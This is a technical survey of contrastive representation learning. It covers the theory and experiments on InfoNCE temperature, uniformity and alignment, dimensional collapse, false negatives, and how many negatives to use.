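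On text, the two terms did clearly worse, by 3.8 and 2.9 points, although the paper describes the results as "comparable or better". One possible reason is that the method adapted for text, Quick-Thought Vectors, is further from the theorem's assumptions than the image methods are. It treats neighbouring sentences as positive pairs, uses two different encoders, and normalises the embeddings only at evaluation.

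A correlation across hundreds of encoders could come from a third factor, such as longer training, so Wang and Isola also ran an intervention. They took an STL-10 encoder trained with a poor temperature, τ = 2.5, and continued training it on L_align, L_uniform, or both. Training on only one term improved that term but worsened the other and the classification accuracy. With both, accuracy rose steadily. Both terms also mattered when they trained encoders from scratch with different weights. Weighting alignment far more heavily than uniformity produced complete collapse, but accuracy stayed good as long as the ratio of the weights was not too large, for example below 4.

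The intervention is better evidence than the correlation, and it shows that neither property is enough alone. But it started from one badly trained encoder, and further training changes much more about an encoder than these two measures. The measures also depend on the positive pairs for any information about which images belong together. An encoder that scattered photographs evenly over the sphere regardless of content could score perfectly on both measures for new pairs from the same photographs.

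### The best arrangement of a finite set

Because n images can't cover the whole sphere, the natural substitute is to space them as far apart as possible. In *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Lu and Steinerberger (2020) worked out the best spacing when each embedding can move freely on the sphere, without a network producing it. If the dimension d is at least n − 1, the best arrangement is a regular simplex, in which every two points have the same similarity, −1/(n − 1). Two points lie opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

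Suppose each positive pair already coincides. The loss for image i is then

log( 1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp((s_ij − 1)/τ) )

The exponential function curves upwards, so for a given average similarity, the sum over the negatives is smallest when they are all equally similar to the anchor. The function log(1 + a·eˣ), with a > 0, also curves upwards, so the average loss is smallest when all anchors have the same average similarity to their negatives. The loss then depends only on the average similarity between different images, which can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), as we saw from the length of a sum of unit vectors. Only the simplex reaches the minimum at all three steps, and this holds for any positive τ.

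The temperature changes the minimum loss. For four images, the minimum is 0.58 at τ = 1 and about 0.000005 at τ = 0.1, but the best arrangement is a tetrahedron in both cases. Lu and Steinerberger also proved that, at every temperature, the best arrangement approaches an even spread over the sphere as n grows and d stays fixed. This agrees with Wang and Isola's theorem, although the proof is different.

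Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, proved the simplex result again for the CLIP form of InfoNCE with an explicit temperature. Each image embedding coincides with its caption embedding, and the pairs form a simplex. They also analyzed the sigmoid loss used in SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, which is the two-way noise-contrastive loss with a temperature and an offset added to the scores. They showed that the simplex minimizes this loss only when τ is small enough. Above a threshold, all image embeddings move to one point and all caption embeddings to the opposite point, so each image is as far as possible from its own caption.

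The likely reason is that, at a high temperature and with no offset, the sigmoid loss gives every pair nearly the same gradient weight, so the n − 1 negatives together push much harder than the one positive pulls. In InfoNCE, the total push from the negatives always equals the pull from the positive.

### If the best arrangement ignores τ, why does τ matter?

SimCLR's linear evaluation accuracy was 58.0% at τ = 1 and 64.4% at τ = 0.1, although the results above suggest that temperature doesn't matter. Reaching the simplex would also be bad, because a spaniel's embedding would be exactly as far from a terrier's as from a bicycle's. The difference between theory and practice must come from the assumptions behind the proofs.

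A real encoder uses the same weights for every image, so it can't place each embedding independently. SimCLR's encoders did not get close to the optimum, a simplex, where matching accuracy would be 100%. Their accuracy was 59.1% at τ = 1 and 87.8% at τ = 0.1. The important property for such an encoder is how much the loss rises as the embeddings depart from the simplex, which depends heavily on τ.

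For example, suppose an encoder with 128-dimensional embeddings sends all images to only 256 points, the two ends of each coordinate axis, in equal numbers. The spreading term from Wang and Isola's limit takes these values:

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even spread | 0.0039 | 0.39 |
| 256 points | 0.0042 | 4.47 |
| Equivalent drop in positive similarity | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

The last row gives the drop in average positive similarity that would raise the loss by the same amount as the difference. At τ = 1, an encoder can lump thousands of photographs together with almost no increase in the loss, and a tiny improvement in alignment offsets that increase. At τ = 0.1, lumping them together raises the loss much more. So two losses with the same optimum can lead a limited network to quite different embeddings. None of the papers tests this explanation directly, but the rise in matching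 accuracy at low temperatures fits it.

The simplex proof also assumes that each image has its own positive partner, which no other image shares. In practice, a tight crop of grass might come from a photograph of a dog or of a cow. If augmentation could turn any image into any other, perfect alignment would force all the embeddings to one point, and the optimum would have to be a compromise between aligning positive pairs and spreading the embeddings apart.

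*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised case of this kind, building on work by Zimmermann and colleagues. Each input comes from a hidden point on a sphere, and its positive partner comes from another hidden point, with a probability density proportional to exp(κs). Here s is the similarity of the two hidden points, and a large κ means that augmentation changes little. With unlimited negatives, the loss measures how well the encoder's distribution, proportional to exp(s/τ), matches the true one. An encoder that recovers the hidden points exactly gives a perfect match if τ = 1/κ. At other temperatures its scores are too sharp or too flat, so in this setting the best temperature depends on how much augmentation changes the inputs.

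In this ideal case, Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that every encoder that minimises the loss recovers the hidden points up to a rotation or reflection. The proof requires that the two points in a positive pair can lie anywhere relative to each other, even if only rarely. Real augmentations leave many features unchanged. Cropping, for example, never changes an object's class. When pairs are limited in this way, an encoder that distorts the hidden geometry can have a lower loss than any that preserves it. A corrected version of InfoNCE makes the encoders that preserve the geometry optimal again, but others can be optimal too. The solution that training finds then depends on the network's design, and the group's experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this.

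Training compares only images in the same batch. Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, proved that the simplex is still the best arrangement for free embeddings if training uses every possible batch of a given size and d is at least n − 1, although the loss values differ from those of a single batch of all the images. With batches of two, leaving out even one possible batch changes the optimum.

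Suppose four images are embedded in three dimensions and compared two at a time, but images 1 and 2 are never compared with each other. Nothing pushes these two apart, so in the best arrangement they coincide, on the far side of the sphere from images 3 and 4. The best arrangement now depends on the temperature. Images 3 and 4 have a similarity of −0.13 at τ = 1 and −0.46 at τ = 0.1, whereas all similarities are −0.33 in the regular tetrahedron that forms when every pair is compared.

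In real training with 1.28 million images and batches of 4,096, two given images share a batch about once in 313 passes over the data. Over 100 passes, about 73% of pairs are never in the same batch. Missing these comparisons probably has a much weaker effect than in the example with free embeddings, because a network that learns to separate one dog from one bicycle will tend to separate other dogs from other bicycles too.

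The best arrangement can be independent of the temperature τ even when some pairs are never compared. If the batches never change and share no images, each batch has a separate loss, and its best arrangement is its own simplex at any τ. An image in one batch can then coincide with an unrelated image in another. Reshuffling the data before each pass avoids this. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* analyses fixed, non-overlapping batches and shows that positive pairs still coincide at the optimum.

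A simplex of n points needs n − 1 dimensions, so SimCLR's 128-dimensional embedding space can hold a simplex of at most 129 points. Cho and colleagues note that many practical cases exceed this limit, and that finding the best arrangement is then an open problem in general. For n = 2d, where d is the number of dimensions, they showed that if the points come in opposite pairs, the best arrangement puts them at the two ends of each axis, like the 256 points above.

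*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) covers the range from d + 2 to 2d points in d dimensions, for classifiers trained with a loss of the same form. As τ approaches zero, many arrangements are equally good, and in all of them the points are at least a right angle apart. At positive temperatures, their losses differ. For example, six points in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. The tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss at low temperatures, but the triangles do at high ones.

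The best arrangement can depend on τ when dimensions are limited, but the effect looks too small to explain much. By the formula of Alcala and colleagues, the triangles' average loss is 0.001 lower than the tetrahedron's at τ = 1 and about 0.00001 higher at τ = 0.1. Their theorem also compares only arrangements that are optimal as τ approaches zero, so at high temperatures some other arrangement might have a lower loss than both. Lu and Steinerberger's limit suggests that, with millions of images in 128 dimensions, the optimum is close to an even spread at any temperature. The limits of the network and the overlap between positive pairs seem better explanations for the difference between 58.0% and 64.4%.

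### Dimensional collapse

Embeddings spread evenly over the sphere would vary in every direction, but trained embeddings don't. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR for 100 passes over ImageNet and measured how much its 128-dimensional embeddings, *z*, varied along 128 perpendicular directions. The variation was practically zero along a number of them. Researchers had already seen this in methods without negatives, but one might expect negatives to prevent it by pushing embeddings apart.

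The spreading term only weakly favors using all 128 dimensions, because 64 already leave enough room for almost all pairs to be nearly at right angles. If the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere in 64 dimensions instead of 128, L_uniform at t = 2 rises only from −3.94 to −3.88, and the spreading term of InfoNCE rises by 0.016 at τ = 0.5 and by 0.38 at τ = 0.1.

Jing and colleagues identified two causes in simplified linear networks. One is strong augmentation. In a single-layer network, the weights along an input direction grow if different images vary more in that direction than augmented copies of the same image do, and shrink exponentially if the copies vary more. For example, if colour distortion changes a photograph's hue by more than hue normally varies between photographs, such a network learns to ignore hue. In a simulation with 16 input directions, 8 of them with added noise,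 the weights vanished when the noise was strong.

The other cause operates even with weak augmentation, when the network has more than one layer. The two weight matrices line up during training, so that each direction has a pair of strengths, one per layer. Each strength grows at a rate proportional to its own value times the square of its partner's. If both strengths are 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the directions are otherwise alike, the strengths in the first direction grow 125 times as fast. The weak directions fall further behind, and the embeddings end up mostly in a few strong ones.

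### What the projection head does about it

Because SimCLR keeps only the encoder's output, *h*, collapse in *z* matters only if it reaches *h*. Jing and colleagues found that *h* collapsed without a projection head but not with one. Linear evaluation after 100 passes over ImageNet gave these results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, two-layer head | 66.5% |
| SimCLR, one linear layer as head | 61.1% |
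| SimCLR, no head | 51.5% |
| DirectCLR, no head | 62.7% |

Their own method, DirectCLR, applies the loss directly to a fixed subset of the coordinates of *h*. It is based on their analysis of the linear head. The encoder's last layer can rotate to match the head, so the head only needs to scale coordinates. The head's weights lose directions anyway, so it may as well drop some from the start. Further tests mostly supported this. A fixed head that only drops coordinates scored 62.7%, while one that only rotates scored 52.2%, hardly better than no head. The coordinates of *h* outside the subset still learn something useful because ResNet's last block adds its input to its output, so they receive features that the loss did train.

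DirectCLR beat the linear projection head but not the two-layer one, and Jing and colleagues say their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear head works.

In *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 at τ = 0.5 with augmentations of varying strength. They used a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear projection head that reduces its output from 512 dimensions to 128. Stronger augmentation left fewer usable directions in the head's weights. The encoder's output kept nearly all 512 directions, and its accuracy was best under the strong augmentation that collapsed the head most.

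Their explanation is that the head learns to ignore augmentation so that the encoder doesn't have to. Cropping or recolouring an image moves *h* in some direction, and the head can make the two copies match by discarding that direction. The more directions the augmentations affect, the more the head has to discard. The encoder can then keep information, such as colour, that the loss treats as noise but that might be useful for a later task. If so, some collapse in *z* is a sign that the head is working, and the number of directions in *z* is a poor guide to the quality of *h*.

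*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a practical guide, also places the collapse after the head, not before it. Collapse in *h* itself is more of a concern, because the guide cites several studies that link dimensional collapse to worse performance. It also reports that measures of collapse can predict, without any labels, how well embeddings will do on later tasks.

*On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) finds the same problem outside images, in networks that embed graphs such as molecules, and traces it to the layers that combine information from neighbouring nodes and from the whole graph. The encoder's design can cause the collapse in these networks, so changing the temperature or adding negatives may not fix it.

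## False negatives and the cost of spreading embeddings too far

InfoNCE can also spread embeddings too far, because it pushes apart every pair of different photographs, even when both show dogs. A false negative is a negative that shares the anchor's class, and pushing it away works against any later task that depends on the class.

False negatives, which are negatives from the anchor's own class, are common. If negatives are drawn at random from C equally common classes, an anchor with M negatives has M/C false negatives on average. With 255 negatives and 100 classes, the average is about 2.6, and 92% of anchors have at least one. With 10 classes, the average is about 26. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average is about 8 for SimCLR's 8,190 negatives and about 66 for MoCo's 65,536.

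These counts depend on which labels matter. An image of a second spaniel is a false negative if the later task is to name breeds, but a true negative if the task is to tell individual dogs apart. The encoder finishes training before anyone has to choose the task, so no loss can treat such pairs correctly for every use.

### Classmates among the hardest negatives

An encoder that has begun to recognise fur and ears gives two dogs similar embeddings, so negatives from the anchor's own class tend to be among the hardest. A low temperature concentrates the repulsion on these hard negatives. Suppose an anchor has 255 negatives from 100 classes, with similarity 0.6 to those in its own class and 0.1 to the rest. The same-class negatives are 1% of the total, but they receive 1.6% of the repulsion at τ = 1, 11% at τ = 0.2, 60% at τ = 0.1 and 93% at τ = 0.07. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that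 the very hardest negatives do more harm at a low temperature.

The loss does not correct for false negatives. Wang and Liu point out that swapping the embeddings of two images, along with those of their augmented copies, leaves the loss unchanged, even if the swap places a dog among images of bicycles. Any grouping by class has to come from the network's design and the augmentations.

### Uniformity against tolerance

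Wang and Liu define tolerance as the average cosine similarity between embeddings of images in the same class. It is 1 when all images in each class have the same embedding, and about 0 when the embeddings are spread evenly without regard to class. High tolerance does not guarantee good embeddings, because an encoder that gives every image the same embedding also has a tolerance of 1.

"Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss" compares tolerance with uniformity, which it reports as −L_uniform, so higher values mean a more even spread. The two conflict even for an ideal encoder, especially when there are few classes. If 10 classes each occupy one corner of a regular simplex, the tolerance is 1 and the uniformity (at t = 2) is 2.2. With 100 classes the uniformity rises to 3.6, still below the 3.9 of an even spread in 128 dimensions.

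Wang and Liu tested how temperature moves an encoder between the two by training encoders at 12 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, on the same four data sets they used to compare losses. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-18 for the others, with batches of 128. The table shows four of the ImageNet-100 runs.

| τ | Linear evaluation | Uniformity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.53% | 3.92 | 0.093 |
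| 0.3 | 75.10% | 3.69 | 0.380 |
| 0.7 | 69.03% | 3.32 | 0.427 |
| 1.0 | 63.57% | 3.08 | 0.456 |

As the temperature rises, uniformity falls and tolerance grows, while accuracy rises and then falls. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on all four data sets, but the curves were not equally steep on both sides of the peak. The paper's supplement gives an accuracy of 65.49% at τ = 1, which doesn't change the pattern.

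| Data set | Classes | Best accuracy | Points lost at τ = 0.07 | Points lost at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83.78% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.47% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 56.44% | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 75.41% | 3.9 | 9.9 |

A high temperature did more harm when there were 100 classes to separate, as the simplex calculation suggests. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only four data sets, which also differ in other ways.

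Wang and Liu also found that at low temperatures, an anchor was much more similar to its positive than to its nearest negatives. At high temperatures, the similarity between anchor and positive moved towards 1, so the encoder was less sensitive to augmentation, but the nearest negatives were harder to tell from the positive.

They conclude that a good temperature is a compromise between uniformity and tolerance. The sweep fits that account, but their other experiments show that uniformity and tolerance don't fully determine accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the equal-push loss restricted to the nearest negatives had a uniformity of 3.85 and a tolerance of 0.030. The ordinary loss at τ = 0.07 had almost the same values, 3.86 and 0.04, but its accuracy was five points lower. On SVHN, equal push on all negatives gave the least uniform encoder in the study but a tolerance of only 0.074, so reducing uniformity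 doesn't always increase tolerance.

A classifier needs samples from the same class to be closer to each other than to samples from other classes. Tolerance can't measure this because it averages similarity only within classes, so low tolerance does no harm if similarities between different classes are lower still.

### Subtracting the classmates

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, first tested how much false negatives reduce accuracy. When they used CIFAR-10's labels to draw negatives only from other classes, accuracy rose. Their debiased loss is designed to recover some of that gain without labels.

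Let ρ be the probability that a random example shares the anchor's class. The average of exp(s/τ) over random examples is then a mixture:

average over all = ρ × (average over classmates) + (1 − ρ) × (average over other classes)

The loss should contain only the last average, and we can solve for it:

average over other classes = (average over all − ρ × average over classmates) / (1 − ρ)

The batch's negatives provide an estimate of the average over all. For the average over classmates, the method uses the positive, since an augmented copy of the anchor certainly shares its class. The sum over the M negatives in the denominator of the loss then becomes

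M × max( (mean_neg exp(s_j/τ) − ρ exp(s₊/τ)) / (1 − ρ), e^(−1/τ) )

The second argument of the max is the smallest value that exp(s/τ) can take. Without it, a noisy estimate could go below zero, and the loss would need the logarithm of a negative number.

Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.8 to its positive, 0.6 to one negative from its own class, and 0 to nine negatives from other classes. At τ = 0.5 the ordinary sum over the negatives is 12.3, whereas ten true negatives at 0 would give 10. With ρ = 0.1, the corrected value is 8.2. It overshoots because an altered copy of the same photograph is closer to the anchor than a typical image from its class. The overshoot is far worse at τ = 0.1, where the average over the negatives is 41 and the amount to subtract is 298. The corrected value is therefore set to its floor, and this anchor's negatives stop pushing it away.

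Chuang and colleagues trained SimCLR with a ResNet-50 at τ = 0.5, and the correction raised linear evaluation accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26 points. On ImageNet-100, where they modified a different contrastive method, accuracy rose from 73.58% to 73.86% with ρ = 0.005 and to 74.6% with ρ = 0.01, the true class frequency. Estimating the average over same-class examples from several augmented copies helped further, and with them the debiased loss beat an ordinary SimCLR trained for 50% longer. Since τ = 0.5 is above the best value in Wang and Liu's sweep, I'm unsure how much of the gain on small images would remain against a baseline with a better temperature.

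The method needs a value for ρ, which users must estimate or find by trying several. It also assumes that all classes are about equally common and that a copy of the anchor is a fair sample of its class. Chuang and colleagues report gains on unbalanced data too, but a single constant will subtract too much from anchors in rare classes and too little from those in common ones. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces the constant with a frequency that depends on the anchor.

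*I-Con* (2025) raises a different objection, that the corrected softmax no longer gives true probabilities, which makes the method hard to extend to clustering or supervised training. It keeps the standard softmax and adds uncertainty to the target, so that the positive no longer has all of the target probability.

### Harder negatives, with a correction

The debiased loss reduces the influence of false negatives but does not help find useful true negatives. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) wanted negatives that belong to a different class from the anchor but that the encoder currently places near it.

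Drawing such negatives directly would mean changing how training builds its batches. The method keeps the ordinary batch and reweights it instead. Each negative gets the weight

w_j = exp(h s_j/τ) / mean_neg exp(h s_k/τ)

where h ≥ 0 sets the hardness and the weights average one. The weighted exponentials then replace the plain ones in the debiased formula, and the rest of the correction stays the same. With h = 0 every weight is one, which gives back the debiased loss. The change takes two extra lines of code and almost no computation.

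If we treat the weights as fixed, the push is divided among the negatives as it would be at a temperature of τ/(1 + h), while the positive's term keeps the original τ. In the worked example with negatives at similarities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.2, raising h from 0 to 1 at τ = 0.5 increases the hardest negative's share of the push from 54% to 78%.

After 400 passes over the data with 510 negatives per anchor, Robinson and colleagues' hard negative sampling beat SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, which is 3.2 and 1.9 points better than the best debiased loss. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SimCLR scored 53.4%, the debiased loss 53.7% and hard negative sampling 57.0%. On CIFAR-10, it gained slightly with few negatives and not at all with many. It matched SimCLR's 400-pass performance after 60 passes on STL-10 and 125 on CIFAR-100. A lower temperature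 also concentrates the repulsion on the hardest negatives, so tuning τ alone might give some of these gains.

Raising h too far lowered accuracy, and one experiment shows why. When labels were used to choose the positives, so that the correction subtracted examples that really shared the anchor's class, accuracy rose with h until it levelled off. When augmented copies of the anchor are used instead, the correction is only approximate, and a large h puts the weight on the negatives nearest the anchor, many of which belong to its class and have not been corrected for. This is the best evidence here that false negatives limit how heavily the loss can usefully weight the nearest negatives. The method also needs a value for ρ. On sentences, any ρ above zero caused numerical problems, so those runs used hard weighting with no correction.

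Similarities in the trained encoders support the earlier point about tolerance. On STL-10, plain SimCLR gave pairs from the same class higher similarities than the hard, debiased version did. The hard version gave pairs from different classes much lower similarities, and its distributions for same-class and different-class pairs overlapped less.

### Using the labels

With labels for the training images, there is no need to guess which negatives are false. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, count every classmate in the batch as a positive. Let A be the set of an anchor's positives, which includes its own second view, and |A| their number. The loss for the anchor is

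L = −(1/|A|) Σ_{a in A} log( exp(s_a/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ) )

This is the ordinary InfoNCE loss computed once for each positive and then averaged. The denominator includes the other positives, so the loss can't reach zero when there are several. Its lowest value is log |A|, which occurs when the positives have equal probability and the negatives have zero.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a positive's similarity to the anchor is (p_a − 1/|A|)/τ, where p_a is the positive's softmax probability and |A| is the number of positives. Training therefore pulls a positive towards the anchor if its probability is below 1/|A| and pushes it away if its probability is above 1/|A|. Suppose there are two positives, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the negatives are negligible. At τ = 0.1 their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so training pulls the farther positive in and pushes the nearer one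 out until both are equally similar to the anchor.

Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging over the positives inside the logarithm. Each positive's share of the pull is then proportional to exp(s_a/τ), so the positive at similarity 0.9 would get 95% of it and the one that needs to move closer would get 5%. With a ResNet-50, this version reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% when the average was outside the logarithm.

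| Data set | SimCLR | Ordinary supervised training | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 75.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

The supervised contrastive loss gains much more over SimCLR than over ordinary supervised training, which it beats by only half a point on ImageNet. Supervised training with a stronger augmentation reached 78.6%. The gain disappeared after the encoders were trained further on each of 12 other image data sets, where the average scores were 84.81 for SimCLR, 84.67 for ordinary supervised training and 84.27 for the supervised contrastive loss. Treating images from the same ImageNet class as negatives evidently did no harm on those tasks, perhaps because many of them need distinctions that ImageNet's classes don't make.

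The strongest of the three assumptions is that every training image has a correct label. Requiring labels gives up the main advantage of contrastive learning, and wrong or poisoned labels can then affect the encoder.

### Do more negatives help or hurt?

Early experiments found that larger batches help, even though they contain more negatives from the anchor's own class. For example, SimCLR's accuracy fell by several points as its batch size decreased. Huang and colleagues showed that more negatives keep the gradient from shrinking on easy anchors. A larger set is also more likely to include every class the encoder has to separate.

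SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, so adding negatives also changes how many images contribute to each weight update. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* that such early experiments can't show which change helped. Storing past embeddings makes it possible to add negatives without changing the batch size. Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy with batches of 256 and a store of 8,192 embeddings, slightly better than with batches of 6,144 and no store.

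*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a theory that predicts harm from false negatives. In its model, the anchor and its partner are independent draws from the same class, and negatives are draws from all classes. With one negative, consider the loss max(0, 1 + z·z₋ − z·z₊). If the negative comes from the anchor's class, a class collision, then z₋ and z₊ have the same distribution, so the difference between the two dot products averages zero and the average loss is at least 1 for any encoder. The amount by which it exceeds 1 depends on how widely the class's embeddings are scattered.

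They then bounded the error of a later classifier by the loss on collision-free examples plus a multiple of that scatter. With many classes, the multiple grows roughly as M/C. The bound gets worse with every extra negative, and they gave examples in which too many negatives lead training to choose a worse encoder. They also trained encoders on CIFAR-100 and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class. The paper describes the results in one place as showing that extra negatives are harmful beyond a threshold, and in another as showing only that they stop helping.

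Ash and colleagues tightened the bound and found a trade-off in place of steady harm. Their multiplier is proportional to

1 / ( M (1 − 1/C)^M )

The factor M, the number of negatives, reflects coverage, since more negatives include more of the classes. The other factor is the probability that no negative shares the anchor's class, which shrinks exponentially as M grows. The multiplier is lowest when M is close to C, the number of classes. With 100 classes, using 10 negatives makes the multiplier four times its minimum, and using 1,000 makes it about 850 times its minimum.

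They illustrated this with two encoders. One merges classes in pairs, and the other separates all the classes but scatters each one a little. When the number of negatives M is small, examples from two merged classes rarely appear as each other's negatives, so the merging encoder can have the lower loss. At moderate M, the separating encoder has the lower loss. At large M, collisions penalise its scatter, and the merging encoder has the lower loss again. In their text experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as M increased, and the best M depended on the number of classes. In their image experiments, the number of negatives sometimes made no difference.

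Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, resolved much of the conflict by pointing out that the predicted harm came from upper bounds. The contrastive loss grows without limit as M increases, while the classifier's loss for a given encoder stays bounded, so a bound that rises with M may only be getting looser. The bound is very loose for MoCo, which works well even though the formula gives a multiplier of about 10²⁸ with its 65,536 negatives and 1,000 classes. The two-encoder example isn't conclusive either, because neither encoder minimises the loss.

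They therefore studied the encoder that minimises the loss, in the same model but with classes that don't overlap. For any encoder, giving a whole class the embedding of one randomly chosen member doesn't raise the loss on average. So for any number of negatives, some optimal encoder maps each class to a single point. If the classes are also equally common, those points form a simplex and a linear classifier separates them perfectly. Awasthi and colleagues conjecture that the same holds when some classes are more common than others, and their numerical simulations support this. They also cite two other groups who improved the bounds and reached a similar conclusion.

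Awasthi and colleagues' result depends heavily on how their theoretical model forms positive pairs. In that model, the anchor's positive is a random member of its class, so minimising the loss directly pulls the class together. In SimCLR, the positive is another view of the same photograph, and nothing directly pulls two different dogs towards each other. Suppose a SimCLR anchor has similarity 1 with its positive, three of its 255 negatives belong to its own class, the other negatives have similarity 0 with it, and τ = 0.1. The loss is 1.39 if the three same-class negatives also have similarity 1 with the anchor, but 0.01 if they have similarity 0. Awasthi and colleagues call their assumptions restrictive and leave open the possibility that more negatives could do harm through finite data, the optimiser or the network's design.

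Later theory has not settled on one account of the role of negatives. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats them as a random sample for estimating the class centres, so each additional negative improves the estimate. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) still uses a bound whose scatter term grows with the number of negatives. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) drops the questionable assumption that the anchor and its partner are independent draws from the class, and derives a bound like that of Arora and colleagues for a single negative.

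The experiments mostly point to diminishing returns from adding negatives. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) trained on image–caption pairs with a fixed pool of negatives shared by all anchors, so the pool's size could be varied independently. Performance rose as the pool grew, then levelled off. The paper proves that the useful number of negatives should grow in proportion to the number of training pairs when anchors share their negatives, but only as the square root of that number when each anchor has its own. In the experiments, fewer shared negatives were needed than the theory implies.

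Graphs may be an exception. *Does GCL Need a Large Number of Negative Samples?* (2025) argues that using every other node as a negative makes it harder to separate nodes with different meanings, and reports that a very small, representative set works better and trains faster. Methods for knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked pairs of entities, typically use a fixed 128 or 256 negatives per fact. *How Many and How Much?* (2026) treats both that number and the weight of each negative as open questions.

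## Fixed, learned and varying temperatures

The best temperature depends on several things, including the number of negatives. Most researchers try a few values or copy one from an earlier paper, and 0.07 is among the most copied.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) chose a temperature of 0.07 by experiment in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, where they trained an encoder to tell every ImageNet photograph from every other. They used a two-way noise-contrastive loss with 4,096 negatives per image. After training, they used the same temperature to classify each image by a weighted vote among its 200 nearest training images. A neighbour with similarity s to the image had weight exp(s/0.07), so a neighbour at similarity 0.8 counted about four times as much as one at 0.7.

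In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) adopted the same value, 0.07, for MoCo, although MoCo uses the InfoNCE softmax and far more negatives. CLIP also starts training at 0.07. For sentences, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) trained SimCSE at 0.05 in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*. SimCSE makes a positive pair by encoding one sentence twice with different random units switched off.

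| Method | Training data | Setting | τ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance discrimination | ImageNet | 4,096 negatives | 0.07 | Experiment |
| MoCo | ImageNet | 65,536 negatives, linear head | 0.07 | Earlier paper |
| MoCo v2 | ImageNet | 65,536 negatives, two-layer head | 0.2 | Best of six values |
| SimCLR | ImageNet | Batches of 4,096, 100 passes | 0.1 | Best of four |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | Over 300 passes | 0.5 | Best of three |
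| CLIP | 400 million image–caption pairs | Batches of 32,768 | Learned, from 0.07 down to 0.01 at most | Training |
| SimCSE | 1 million Wikipedia sentences | BERT encoder | 0.05 | Method's default |

### Why the best value moves

MoCo v2 provides the cleanest evidence because only the projection head changed between the two sets of runs. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MoCo for 200 passes over ImageNet at six temperatures, first with its original linear head and then with a two-layer head. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in per cent.

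| τ | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 60.6 | 60.7 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| Two-layer head | 62.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

With the new head, the best temperature doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Adding the head but leaving τ at 0.07 would have shown a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 5.5 between the two best settings. Comparing methods at a single shared temperature can mislead in the same way. The choice of temperature also depends on how one measures quality. The new head and temperature together added 5.6 points in linear evaluation, but only half a point to the average precision of an object detector that started from the same encoder.

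In SimCLR's appendix, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 to 4,096 images at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In runs longer than 300 passes through the data, 0.5 was best at every batch size, but the results at 0.1 improved as batches grew. Three temperatures are too few to detect a small shift in the optimum, and a calculation suggests the shift would be small. The largest τ that gives a perfectly aligned positive a probability of 0.9 against negatives at similarity 0 falls only from 0.119 to 0.089 when the batch grows from 256 images to 4,096. The appendix provides less evidence about training length, because its finding covers only runs that had more or less converged. On ImageNet, with 100 passes, 0.1 beat 0.5 by almost four points, but the two experiments differ in their data as well as their length.

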